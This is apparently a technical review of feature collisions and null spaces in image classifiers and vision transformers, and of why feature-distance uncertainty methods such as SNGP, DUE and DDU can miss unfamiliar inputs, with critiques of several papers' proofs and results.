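They also ran the method on DeiT-S, a small vision transformer, and on networks trained to resist attacks that change each pixel value by up to 4/255. To see how far high confidence extends between the arms, they sampled triangles with a source photograph at one corner and two of its end images at the others. Differences are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network and training | Typical difference from target | Largest pixel difference | Confidence at source | Confidence on straight lines | Confidence in triangles |
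|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, normal | 0.008 | 0.046 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial | 0.029 | 0.746 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| DeiT-S, normal | 0.011 | 0.116 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-S, adversarial | 0.046 | 0.821 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.59 |

Paths in the adversarially trained networks end further from the target. At least one pixel typically remains far from its target value, and traces of the source are sometimes visible, such as parts of a terrier in a picture of a meerkat. In that sense these networks are harder to fool. But the adversarially trained ResNet-50's confidence stays high over much more of the triangles, and Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes insensitivity worse.

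The adversarially trained network's triangles do not reach as close to the targets as the normal ResNet-50's, but this explains only part of the gap in average confidence. In tests with fewer iterations, the normal ResNet-50 had an average confidence in the triangles of 0.70 when it stopped at a difference of 0.052, and 0.61 when it stopped at 0.019. The adversarially trained network ended between these two distances, at 0.029, and averaged 0.83.

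The evidence for DeiT-S is weaker. The adversarially trained version has lower confidence both on the lines and in the triangles, though it is also less confident about the source photographs. On CIFAR-10, the confidence of three adversarially trained networks fell by at most 0.1 from its source value over more than 99 percent of the triangles, compared with 81 percent for a normal network. But their paths ended much further from the targets, at a typical difference of 0.11 to 0.13, compared with 0.02 for the normal network.

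### Features, logits and a single confidence

The procedures do not all hold the same thing constant. Smith and colleagues aim at the features, SiMEC's runs on digits at the network's ten outputs, and Level Set Traversal at the confidence in one class. For ResNet-50, the corresponding constraints leave these null spaces:

| Held constant | Numbers fixed | Null directions, at least |
|---|---|---|
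| All features | 2,048 | 148,480 |
| All logits | 1,000 | 149,528 |
| Confidence in one class | 1 | 150,527 |

If the features stay constant, so do the logits, because the last layer computes them from the features alone. If the logits stay constant, so does every confidence. Neither statement holds in reverse. The last layer's weight matrix has 1,000 rows and 2,048 columns, so the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without changing the logits.

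The gap between logits and confidence is even wider, especially when the confidence is high. If the logit for "goose" is 20 and the other 999 are zero, the confidence in "goose" is 0.999998. Raising its logit to 30 is a large change for the network, but it adds only about 0.000002 to the confidence.

Level Set Traversal checks only the network's confidence in one class, although Balasubramanian and colleagues describe changes that "leave network activations unchanged" in their conclusion. Two images that ResNet-50 classifies as a goose with a confidence of 0.99 can have very different features. The goose-to-terrier path therefore shows that the classifier's answer can stay the same while the subject of the image changes completely, but it doesn't show whether the features would also stay the same.

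A version for features would replace the single gradient with the full projection P and the confidence correction with −Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹(f(x) − y₀). In the timings above, one gradient took about 2.5 milliseconds per photograph. At that rate, the 2,048 gradients for one step would take about 5 seconds. A path would take about 35 minutes with 400 steps, or about 9 minutes with 100 larger steps. That is slow for thousands of photographs but feasible for a few dozen, provided the paths do not stall before they reach their targets.

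## Null spaces in a network's first layer

A null-space path needs a new Jacobian at every step because null directions usually change from input to input. Directions that the first layer maps to zero stay the same everywhere, so they require neither small steps nor repeated Jacobians. In most networks the first layer is linear apart from added constants, and we can write

f(x) = h(Wx + b)

where W contains the first layer's weights, b contains the constants, and h is the rest of the network. If Wv = 0, then W(x + v) + b equals Wx + b, so h has the same input as before. Therefore f(x + v) = f(x) exactly, for every x. W also sends every multiple of v to zero, so the step can have any length.

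By the chain rule, J(x) is the Jacobian of h multiplied by W. The null space of W therefore lies inside the null space of J(x) at every input, while any other null directions of J(x) depend on h and x. If W is the earlier matrix with rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2), the inputs (3, 1, 1) and (1003, −999, 1) have the same features, whatever h is. By contrast, the null directions of x₁² + x₂² change from point to point, so moving in a straight line along one soon changes the output.

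### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into non-overlapping square patches. Its first layer multiplies each patch by the same matrix to produce a list of numbers called the patch's embedding. A colour patch of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, and its embedding in the ViT-Base model has 768. Changing the patch along any of at least 2,304 independent directions therefore has no effect on anything the network computes. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels has 768 numbers, the same as the embedding, so the matrix is square and may have no null space.

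*Approximate Nullspace Augmented Finetuning for Robust Vision Transformers* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2024) and *Exact feature collisions in neural networks* (Ozbulak, Rao and colleagues, 2026) both measure the dimension of this null space, or nullity, in trained models.

| Model and patch size | Numbers per patch | Embedding | Guaranteed nullity | Liu and colleagues | Ozbulak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
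| ViT-Tiny, 16×16 | 768 | 192 | 576 | 576 | – |
| DeiT-Tiny, 16×16 | 768 | 192 | 576 | – | 576 |
| ViT-Small, 32×32 | 3,072 | 384 | 2,688 | 2,688 | – |
| ViT-Small, 16×16 | 768 | 384 | 384 | 384 | – |
| ViT-Base, 32×32 | 3,072 | 768 | 2,304 | 2,304 | – |
| ViT-Base, 16×16 | 768 | 768 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| DeiT-Base, 16×16 | 768 | 768 | 0 | – | 1 |
| ViT-Base, 8×8 | 192 | 768 | 0 | 0 | – |
| ViT-Large, 32×32 | 3,072 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 2,048 | – |
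| ViT-Large, 16×16 | 768 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Because the patches do not overlap, we can choose a null vector for each one separately. A 224×224 photograph has 49 patches of 32×32 pixels, so the first layer of ViT-Base has 49 × 2,304 = 112,896 null directions for the whole image, three quarters of all input dimensions. If we take the final 768 numbers as features, the network's Jacobian has at least 149,760 null directions at any input. Most of these come from the first layer and are therefore the same for every photograph. With 16×16 patches and a nullity of 2 per patch, only 392 null directions are the same for every photograph.

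An image can move far along these directions even when its pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The permitted images with the same embeddings as a uniform mid-grey image, and therefore exactly the same features, form a region with flat sides. At each corner of this region, at least 112,896 pixel values equal 0 or 1, which puts the corner at a distance of at least 168 from the grey image. No permitted image is more than 194 from the grey image.

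### Two counts for one model

The counts of 2 and 13 for ViT-Base come from models with the same name and shape. A square matrix has a nontrivial null space only if its rows happen to be linearly dependent, so the count depends on how training changed the smallest singular values and on the tolerance below which a value is treated as zero.

Nullity does differ between checkpoints, the files of trained weights. In a supplement, Ozbulak and colleagues report that the filters of several ResNet-18 networks have nullities of 90 after normal training and 84, 83 and 83 after adversarial training of different strengths. The minimum for this layer's shape is 83. A looser tolerance could also turn 2 into 13. A list of the smallest singular values would show which explanation is right.

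The random starting weights are a less likely explanation. A formula in the same supplement implies that a random 768-by-768 matrix with standard normal entries typically has a smallest singular value of about 0.02. Its largest is about 55, so the ratio of smallest to largest is far above single-precision rounding error, and the thirteenth smallest value is larger still. Training probably shrank the other near-zero singular values, for instance through a penalty on large weights, which would reduce the network's response to patterns that photographs rarely contain.

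Ozbulak and colleagues also argue that wider networks are more likely to have colliding features, and they recommend compact ones. But in the table, the nullity of a vision transformer's first layer falls as the embedding gets wider, from 576 to 384 to nearly zero at a patch size of 16. Their proof relies on a result for square random matrices, which gain inputs and outputs together, while widening an embedding adds only outputs.

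### Overlapping patches

The first layer of ResNet-50 also multiplies each patch by the same matrix. A patch has 7 by 7 pixels with three colour values each, or 147 numbers, and the layer has 64 filters, so each patch has at least 83 null directions. Ozbulak and colleagues count 84. But neighbouring patches start only two pixels apart, so a pixel away from the edges belongs to 9 to 16 patches, and a change that is null for one patch usually isn't null for the next. The whole layer maps 150,528 numbers to 802,816, and a matrix of that shape need not have any null directions.

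Ozbulak and colleagues place the patches in the rows of a matrix V, so that the layer computes VW, with one filter in each column of W. Adding a null vector φ to every row of V leaves the product unchanged. But V contains most pixels many times. It has 1,843,968 entries for an image of 150,528 numbers. After φ is added, entries that represent the same pixel generally differ, so the new matrix no longer corresponds to any image. In an earlier version of the paper, Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2022) explain that "input size" for a convolution means the size of this expanded matrix. Their theorem on inevitable collisions therefore applies to expanded matrices and not, in general, to images.

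Adding the same φ to every row produces an image only if the perturbation repeats every two pixels in both directions, ignoring the edges, because neighbouring patches start two pixels apart. Such a pattern has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 free numbers, which must satisfy 64 equations, one for each filter. Usually the only solution is zero. Allowing a different null vector in each patch gives 802,816 equations in 150,528 unknowns, and again the only solution is usually zero.

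Ozbulak and colleagues' reported experiment does not settle the matter. They plot ResNet-50 outputs of at most 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ for inputs made by repeating a null vector. Adding φ to the rows of V would produce first-layer outputs that small, but tiling a real image with 7-by-7 copies of φ generally would not, because only about one patch in 49 would line up with a copy.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, correctly treat the convolution as one large matrix acting on the whole image. They conclude that there is no null space if the filters are linearly independent and the layer has at least as many outputs as inputs. This is a good rule of thumb, but it is not always true. For example, the filters (1, −1, 0) and (0, 1, −1) are linearly independent and give 16 outputs when slid along a row of ten pixels, but adding the same amount to all ten pixels changes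 none of the outputs.

ResNet-50 could therefore have null directions for whole images if none of the 64 filters responded to a particular pattern. Checking this would take little computation. If we assume the image wraps around at its edges, a Fourier transform splits the layer into 12,544 separate matrices of 64 rows and 12 columns, and we can compute the singular values of each.

### Null spaces of later layers

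Ozbulak and colleagues add up the nullities of all the weight matrices in ResNet-50 and get 40,701. This total is not the number of directions in which an image can change without changing its features, because a null vector φ of a later layer gives a collision only if some other image changes the earlier layers' output by exactly φ.

They point out that such an image exists if the old values lie in the interior of the set of values that the earlier layers can produce, because φ can be made short enough to keep the new values in that set. This condition never holds in the early part of ResNet-50. The first layer's 802,816 outputs depend on only 150,528 pixel values, so the set of possible outputs has too few dimensions to have an interior.

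The last layer of a classifier raises the same issue. *SING* (2026) removes the part of a feature vector that lies in this layer's null space, then compares the result with the original vector in a model that relates images to text. The removed part can contain information about colours, textures and backgrounds, but there may be no image whose features differ from the original's only in that part.

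### Harmless perturbations

Chen and colleagues call a perturbation harmless if it leaves the network's output unchanged. To test the idea on CIFAR-10, they changed the stride of the first convolution, the distance between neighbouring patches, so that the layer had fewer outputs than inputs. They also looked for the "least harmful" direction, the one with the smallest singular value, which exists even in a layer without a null space. For ResNet-50 they measured the root-mean-square change in the output:

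| Perturbation | Smallest size | 32 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Least harmful | 0.0003 | 0.0105 |
| Random noise | 0.12 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial | 6.2 | 11.3 |

A harmless perturbation causes change only at the level of rounding error. For the least harmful perturbation, the change grows roughly in proportion to the perturbation's size, as expected for a near-null direction.

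Only the part of a perturbation perpendicular to the first layer's null space affects the output. Adding a large null vector to an adversarial perturbation, as both Chen and colleagues and Ozbulak and colleagues did, therefore neither weakens nor strengthens the attack. Ozbulak and colleagues nevertheless conclude from their results that adversarial risk is worse than researchers thought, and they propose nullity as a possible measure of it. But their supplement gives nullities of 84 for a normally trained ResNet-50 and 83 for each of three adversarially trained ones, so nullity barely distinguishes networks that differ greatly in robustness.

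Chen and colleagues suggest using harmless perturbations to hide private images from people while a network on someone else's server still classifies them. Their altered images had a structural similarity of 0.47 to the originals, on a scale where identical images score 1, and accuracy did not change. Random noise gave a similarity of 0.68 and reduced accuracy by 32 percentage points. Chen and colleagues argue that the original is hard to recover because infinitely many images could have produced the altered one. However, anyone with the weights can remove the altered image's null-space component and obtain exactly the part of the original that is perpendicular to the null space. A model of what photographs look like could then fill in much of the rest.

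They also propose these perturbations as fingerprints, since a vector that is null for one model usually changes the output of another. Shared null vectors are more common than their account suggests. Two ViT-Base models with 32×32 patches each have a null space of 2,304 dimensions in a space of 3,072, so their null spaces must overlap in at least 1,536 dimensions. Ozbulak and colleagues compared the null-space basis vectors of different ResNets, found none in common, and concluded that collisions do not transfer. But a null space has many possible bases, so two null spaces can overlap even if the basis vectors computed for them all differ. Null spaces of 84 and 83 dimensions in a patch of 147 numbers share at least 20 dimensions.

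### Learned similarity scores

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares two images by the features that a pretrained network computes from them, and a score of zero means no difference. If a perturbation lies in the null space of that network's first layer, the score must be zero however much the pixels change. Ozbulak and colleagues report scores of zero for 100 images at several perturbation sizes, while the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a simple pixel-based measure, reflected the change.

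Chen and colleagues measured an LPIPS score of 0.20 for harmless perturbations and 0.30 for random noise. The two results are compatible because LPIPS can miss a perturbation that is null for its own network, but there is no reason to expect it to miss one that is null for a different network.

The usual versions of LPIPS use AlexNet, VGG-16 or SqueezeNet. Ozbulak and colleagues count no null directions in the first layers of VGG-16 and SqueezeNet, even for a single patch. They count 299 per patch in AlexNet, but its patches overlap, so the objection to the ResNet-50 result applies here too. The argument does hold for a similarity score built on a vision transformer with 32×32 patches. Such a score is exactly zero for many pairs of images with very different pixels.

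### Fine-tuning on noise with little effect

Beyond the first layer, a transformer is nonlinear, so a fixed vector will rarely have exactly zero effect at every input. Liu and colleagues give conditions under which some perturbation leaves all the attention heads of a layer unchanged. But the layer also adds its input back through a skip connection, so the perturbation would still reach the next layer.

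They therefore search for approximate null vectors. They add large random noise to the embeddings and adjust it by gradient descent until its average effect on the predicted probabilities, over many images, falls below a threshold ε. In a preliminary experiment, shuffling the entries of such a vector made it much more disruptive, so its effect depends on its direction as well as its size.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to classify images correctly both with and without this noise, searching for new noise every 40 training steps. The table compares the results for ViT-Small with ε = 0.03 to those from fine-tuning with random noise and from TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Values are percentages of images classified correctly, except in the last row, which gives an error score.

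| Test | Original | Random noise | Null-space noise | TRADES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step attack (FGSM) | 13.8 | 23.2 | 26.0 | 38.9 |
| Ready-made adversarial images (DamageNet) | 29.8 | 29.6 | 32.4 | 36.3 |
| Newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2) | 62.5 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 63.4 |
| Art and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 34.7 | 35.1 | 41.6 | 40.9 |
| Sketches | 14.3 | 14.8 | 25.7 | 26.4 |
| Corrupted photographs (error, lower is better) | 71.1 | 54.7 | 56.0 | 73.1 |

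Random noise accounts for most of the improvement against the one-step attack and does slightly better than null-space noise on corrupted photographs. Null-space noise clearly helps on new photographs, renditions and sketches, where random noise adds almost nothing. Liu and colleagues describe the control only as Gaussian "ε-noise", so it may have been much smaller than the noise they learned. Random noise of equal size would be a more convincing control.

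The benefit also depends on the starting model. The average score over all tests rose from 26.5 to 34.5 for ViT-Small and from 34.0 to 39.4 for ViT-Base, but only from 43.4 to 43.6 for a ViT-Base that had already been trained for robustness. The method seems to provide some of the same benefit as other robust training. Adversarial training does considerably better against attacks.

### Collisions caused by ReLU

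The activation function can also make two inputs give the same outputs, even if the weight matrix has no null space. Take a layer with two inputs, an invertible weight matrix, and the outputs ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂ − 1). At (3, 0) the outputs are 3 and 0, and they stay the same for every input (3, x₂) with x₂ up to 1. At (3, 2) the outputs are 3 and 1, both positive, and no other input produces them.

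Li, Zhang and Malik (2019) describe the general case in *Approximate Feature Collisions in Neural Nets*. An input collides with a target if it gives every unit that is on at the target the same value and keeps every other unit off. Each unit that is on imposes an equation, and each unit that is off imposes an inequality, which confines the input to one side of a flat boundary. The colliding inputs therefore form a convex region with flat sides, so any weighted average of them also collides. If the layer has d inputs and k units are on, the region usually has d − k dimensions.

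As in the earlier examples, units that are off can add null directions beyond those the weights guarantee. These extra directions depend on the image, and a step along them must end before any of the off units switches on.

Li and colleagues searched for corners of these regions by gradient descent, pushing one inactive unit at a time as far below zero as possible. They first used a small digit classifier with 256 units in each of two hidden layers. For an image of a 7 they found five corners starting from the image itself and another five starting from a different digit. The second set does not look like a 7 to a person. The network classified all 2,000 random mixtures from each set as a 7 with a confidence of 1.0. The corners were about 1.3 apart on average, compared with 10.2 for two images in the dataset.

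"Null Spaces of Jacobians" repeats the search with VGG-16 on photographs, matching features at the first fully connected layer. For this layer, the theory shows only that the region is convex in the previous layer's outputs, not in pixels, so the evidence that mixtures of images behave alike comes only from the experiment. The network again assigned all 2,000 mixtures to the target class.

To get differences that people can see, Li and colleagues also restricted the search to images assembled from patches of other photographs. One set of corners started from a church, with a cleaver as the target. The network classified every mixture as a cleaver, but with an average confidence of 0.80, compared with 0.999 for the target. Equal features would give equal confidence, so these collisions are only approximate.

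Activation functions that level off, such as the sigmoid, cause approximate collisions in the same way, because large inputs all give nearly the same output. If the function becomes exactly constant, the collisions are exact. *Collision Resistance of Single-Layer Neural Nets* (2026) studies layers with random weights, input coordinates of 1 or −1, and an activation that is constant above some threshold. If the layer has few enough outputs relative to its inputs and the threshold is not too high, an efficient algorithm can choose two inputs that put every unit above the threshold. The two inputs have identical outputs but differ in a fixed fraction of their coordinates, however large the layer is.

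## Why feature distances can miss unfamiliar inputs

Feature collisions are a problem for methods that use features to recognise unfamiliar inputs. A classifier gives every image one of its labels, so a network trained on cats and dogs will label a teapot a cat or a dog, often with high confidence. One remedy is to train several networks and check whether they disagree, but this multiplies the computation. Single-pass methods use one network and treat an input as unfamiliar if its features are far from those of the training images.

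SNGP (short for spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) and DUE replace the network's last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training data. DUE comes from van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. In the simplest case, with one training input x₁ and no noise, the variance at x is

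1 − exp(−‖f(x) − f(x₁)‖²/ℓ²)

where ℓ sets the scale. DDU, which Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) propose in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, keeps the usual last layer. After training, it fits a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and treats an input as unfamiliar if its features have a low density under the resulting mixture. The older method DUQ learns a centre for each class and, as *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) explains, uses the distance to the nearest centre.

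All four methods use x only through f(x). If an unfamiliar input has the same features as x₁, the variance above is zero, however different the two inputs are. This problem, called feature collapse, occurs when the network maps inputs unlike the training data to the same features as training data. Van Amersfoort and colleagues illustrate it with two clusters of points in a plane. An unconstrained network mapped the plane almost onto a line, and mapped a point far from both clusters onto one of them.

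Training for classification encourages features that separate the training classes, but it doesn't require them to preserve other differences between inputs. With a Gaussian process on top of the features, part of the training objective even favours collapse, because it penalises a large determinant of a matrix of similarities between training inputs. For two inputs with similarity s, and ignoring noise, the determinant is 1 − s², which falls to zero as their features become identical.

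### Keeping distances within fixed factors

SNGP, DUE and DDU try to prevent collapse by making the feature map bi-Lipschitz. This means that there are constants L₁ and L₂, both greater than zero, such that for all inputs x and y

L₁‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L₂‖x − y‖

The lower bound keeps distant inputs from having close features, and the upper bound keeps small input changes from moving the features far.

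Residual blocks can satisfy this condition. Such a block computes x + g(x), where the skip connection carries x and a few layers compute g. Suppose g is a contraction, so that it multiplies every distance by at most some L below 1. Then g can cancel at most a fraction L of the difference x − y, and the triangle inequality gives

(1 − L)‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ (1 + L)‖x − y‖

Smith and colleagues state the lower constant as 1/(1 + L) in their background material, which is too large. If g(x) = −x/2, then L is ½ and the block halves every distance, but by their formula at least two thirds of every distance would remain. They use the correct constant, 1 − L, in a later proof.

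The constants of successive blocks multiply, so twelve blocks with L = 0.9 guarantee a lower constant of only 10⁻¹². The condition can therefore hold even when distances shrink to nearly zero.

These methods limit L with spectral normalisation, which rescales each weight matrix during training to keep its largest singular value below a chosen bound. ReLU never increases the distance between two points, so g can stretch that distance by at most the product of the layers' bounds.

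In practice the bounds are usually too loose for the guarantee to hold. Smith and colleagues report that earlier work typically used values between 3 and 6 because they performed better, and *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty methods, uses 6 for SNGP. Any bound of 1 or more allows g(x) = −x, which makes the block map every input to zero. Batch normalisation, a layer that rescales each channel, loosens the limit further. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that in trained ResNets it stretched distances in 95 percent of channels, by factors of up to about 12. SNGP normalises only the convolutions, while DUE also limits batch normalisation.

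### When there are fewer features than inputs

The argument for residual blocks requires as many outputs as inputs, because the block adds x to g(x). Image classifiers have fewer features than inputs, so no positive L₁ can work. If the map is differentiable, a short enough step in a null direction violates the lower bound for any proposed L₁, because the ratio of feature change to step length goes to zero as the step shrinks. Smith and colleagues also prove the result without derivatives, using the facts that a bi-Lipschitz map is one-to-one and that no continuous map to fewer dimensions is one-to-one.

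A detector could tolerate this failure if it affected only inputs that are very close together, but the detector does need distant inputs to have distant features. A single short step does not test this weaker requirement. The null-space path does, because it is used to find distant pairs. Over the full range of pixel values, even this requirement fails, since some image and its negative have equal features although they are at least √(n − m) apart.

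Later papers have often overlooked the result. Mukhoti and colleagues cite Smith and colleagues to support the claim that spectral normalisation makes a network bi-Lipschitz, but the theorem rules this out for their main network, which reduces 3,072 input values to 640 features. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) still lists the claim as an assumption. As an alternative, it proposes appending the raw input to the features, which guarantees a lower bi-Lipschitz constant of 1. However, this guarantee comes entirely from distances between raw inputs, which for images are a poor measure of how much the content differs.

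*Architecture-agnostic Lipschitz-constant Bayesian header and its application to resolve semantically proximal classification* (2026) enforces an upper bound on the last layers of a vision transformer but only assumes that pretraining has kept the rest of the network from collapsing.

### Low and high frequencies

Since the bi-Lipschitz explanation fails, Smith and colleagues offer another reason why these methods might work. They argue that networks with spectral normalisation lose mainly fine detail, which corresponds to the high frequencies when an image is written as a sum of waves. The low frequencies correspond to gradual changes.

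A convolution with stride 2 is the same as an ordinary convolution followed by dropping every second position. Dropping positions can make different signals identical. For example, the rows 1, −1, 1, −1 and 1, 1, 1, 1 both become 1, 1. By the Nyquist–Shannon sampling theorem, keeping every D-th position preserves all waves below 1/D of the highest frequency the image can represent. If the network first filters out the higher frequencies, they cannot be mistaken for lower ones. Low-frequency differences therefore survive downsampling if they survive the residual blocks before it.

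According to a theorem stated by Smith and colleagues, they do survive under two conditions. First, g must be a contraction. Second, the low-frequency band must contain more of the difference between the two inputs to each ReLU than any other band of equal width.

A convolution multiplies each wave by a factor without moving anything to another frequency. A ReLU multiplies the image by a mask of ones and zeros, which spreads each wave over other frequencies. According to the proof, this spreading cannot increase the low-frequency part of a difference that low frequencies dominate. If so, g shrinks that part, and the skip connection preserves at least a fraction 1 − L of it.

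However, the proof replaces the waves by their magnitudes, which leaves out the possibility that they cancel. A row of four pixels gives a counterexample. Let x = (1, 1, 1, −0.9) and y = (0, 0, 0, 0), and let the low band contain only the average. The four frequencies of x − y have magnitudes 2.1, 1.9, 1.9 and 1.9, so the average dominates. Now take g(x) = −0.7 ReLU(x), a contraction with L = 0.7. The block maps x to x + g(x) = (0.3, 0.3, 0.3, −0.9) and leaves y at zero. Both outputs have an average of zero, so the low-frequency distance between them is zero, although according to the theorem at least 30 percent of the original distance should remain. The theorem is therefore false as stated, and whether trained networks preserve low-frequency distances can only be determined by measurement.

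Also, the theorem covers the last feature map, while detectors use features computed from it. In a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10, this map has 8 by 8 positions, and the network averages each channel over all 64 to get its 640 features. This averaging is itself a form of downsampling, and it leaves only the lowest frequency.

### Checks on three datasets

Smith and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10. They measured how often low frequencies dominate and how often g shrinks the low-frequency distance between two inputs. The last three rows of the table give the result for the block with the lowest share.

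| Share that meets the condition | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low frequencies dominate the image | 80% | 86% | 66% |
| Low frequencies dominate the feature map, range over layers and networks | 18–71% | 18–54% | 17–95% |
| g shrinks the distance, bound below 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| g shrinks the distance, bound of 3 to 9 | 55% | 85% | 100% |
| g shrinks the distance, no bound | 60% | 86% | 100% |

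The dominance condition often fails inside the network, so it cannot explain why g nearly always shrinks the distance. Smith and colleagues also describe checking this condition on single images and feature maps, but the theorem concerns the difference between two images or two feature maps.

When the bound exceeded 1, violations were fairly rare on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the first block of the MNIST networks, however, between 31 and 45 percent of cases violated the condition, with large variation between runs, so their description of violations as fairly rare does not hold there. Networks with a loose bound violated the condition more often early in training and mostly satisfied it by the end.

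The perfect scores for bounds below 1 may be less informative than they look. The paper describes the check in two ways, with the low-pass filter applied either after g or before it. If the filter comes first, any contraction passes automatically. On CIFAR-10, networks without a bound also scored 100 percent, so this property cannot explain any benefit of spectral normalisation there.

In a separate test, the search for collisions found low-frequency changes that barely moved the features of standard networks, so low-frequency distances can collapse. When Smith and colleagues inserted a low-pass filter after every residual block and repeated the search, they no longer found such low-frequency changes, although they still found high-frequency ones. This supports the idea that low-frequency collapse depends on high frequencies inside the network. But the filters greatly reduced accuracy (the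 paper does not give the amount), so they are not a practical remedy.

### Sets that keep their distances

The impossibility result applies to any part of the input space that contains a ball, however small. But a detector may only receive inputs from a tiny part of that space, and a map to fewer dimensions can preserve all the distances within a finite or low-dimensional set.

The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma makes this precise for finite sets. For any k points and any distortion δ between 0 and 1, some linear map to m dimensions keeps every squared distance between them within a factor of 1 ± δ, as long as

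m ≥ 4 ln k/(δ²/2 − δ³/3)

For 50,000 images and a distortion of 0.2, the formula gives about 2,500 dimensions. It does not depend on the number of pixels, so photographs with 150,528 input numbers need no more dimensions than smaller images. With the 640 features of the Wide ResNet, the guaranteed distortion for 50,000 images is about 0.44.

A random matrix usually achieves this. If its entries are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/m, it multiplies the squared length of any given difference by a random factor with mean 1 and standard deviation √(2/m). For m = 2,500, the standard deviation is about 0.028, so an error of 0.2 is about seven standard deviations. Errors that large are so rare that usually none of the 1.25 billion pairs has one.

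For photographs, the matrix still has a null space of about 148,000 dimensions, and about 98 percent of the squared length of the difference between two images typically lies in this null space. The matrix preserves the distance between the images because it stretches the remaining component about eightfold. This holds for any images chosen without reference to the matrix, including unfamiliar ones. Someone who knows the matrix can still move an image far away without changing its features by adding a null vector.

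A map to fewer dimensions can also approximately preserve distances within an infinite set. *Quantitative Bounds for Sorting-Based Permutation-Invariant Embeddings* (2025) starts with a bi-Lipschitz map into a space with many more dimensions than the data. It proves that a random linear map can then remove most of the extra dimensions while changing the two bi-Lipschitz constants by at most a small factor. *Bi-Lipschitz Autoencoder With Injectivity Guarantee* (2026) trains a network to flatten the "Swiss roll", a rolled-up sheet in three dimensions, into two. The network unrolled the sheet and approximately preserved distances along it, even though any continuous map from all of three-dimensional space to two dimensions must send some different points to the same output.

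The reply therefore shows that good features are possible, but not that training finds them. A random matrix preserves the difference between two cats and the difference between a cat and a truck equally well, but a classifier benefits from shrinking the difference between the cats.

Restricting the condition to a low-dimensional surface also limits what it guarantees. *Distance-informed Neural Processes* (2025), for example, presents a method intended to preserve meaningful distances on the surface where the inputs lie. An unfamiliar input may lie off that surface, where the condition does not constrain its features.

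### Do the constraints improve detection?

Evidence for the constraints often comes from comparisons that change several things at once. Van Amersfoort and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether they gave higher uncertainty to photographs of house numbers. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An earlier Gaussian-process method scored 0.498 with an unconstrained VGG-19 and 0.959 with a constrained Wide ResNet. Only the Wide ResNet has skip connections, so the architecture may account for much of the difference.

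In tests by Mukhoti and colleagues, DDU scored 0.979 on the same task, compared with 0.944 for an ordinary classifier's softmax outputs and 0.977 for an ensemble of five networks. DDU differs from the ordinary classifier in both its constraint and its use of feature density, so this comparison can't separate their effects either.

Smith and colleagues changed only the bound on g. The table shows their results for networks trained on CIFAR-10, with AUROC in percent. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs of other kinds of objects.

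| Bound on g | Accuracy | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94.5 | 93.5 ± 2.8 | 86.9 ± 0.8 |
| 3 | 95.8 | 94.1 ± 0.7 | 89.7 ± 0.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 93.0 ± 2.5 | 89.2 ± 0.5 |
| None | 95.5 | 95.6 ± 1.6 | 90.2 ± 0.6 |

The unconstrained networks had the highest average on both tests. For house numbers, the differences were within the variation between runs. For CIFAR-100, the networks with a bound of 0.9, tight enough to make g a contraction, did clearly worse. The paper nevertheless tries to explain why constrained networks perform well, and it does not discuss this pattern in its own scores.

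In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the uncertainty also indicates which predictions are wrong. They used images with noise, blur and other corruptions, and simulated driving scenes with changing light and weather. Here the AUROC is the chance that a wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a correct one.

| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | Simulated driving |
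|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of one network | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Ensemble of networks | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

DDU did worst in all three tests and fell below chance on the driving scenes. Its density estimate does not use the predicted confidences, and an image can have unusual features without being hard to classify. SNGP and softmax performed practically equally on the driving scenes, although Postels and colleagues write that SNGP consistently beats softmax.

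They also varied the strength of the constraint in small networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on rotated ones. Stronger penalties made DUQ's uncertainty worse, with a correlation of −0.83. For SNGP and DDU, the correlations were weaker and had opposite signs. The first layer of these networks reduces 784 pixels to 100 numbers, so it has at least 684 null directions regardless of the constraint. Postels and colleagues suspect the more general problem is that Euclidean distance between images means little.

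Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, argue that a small upper constant itself worsens collapse by concentrating the outputs around their average. But dividing every feature by ten also divides the upper constant by ten, without changing which inputs are closest to one another. Their alternative compares features with learned reference vectors. They call it distance-preserving because it has an upper bound, but a map that sends every input to the same point also has one.

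### Results from 2025 and 2026

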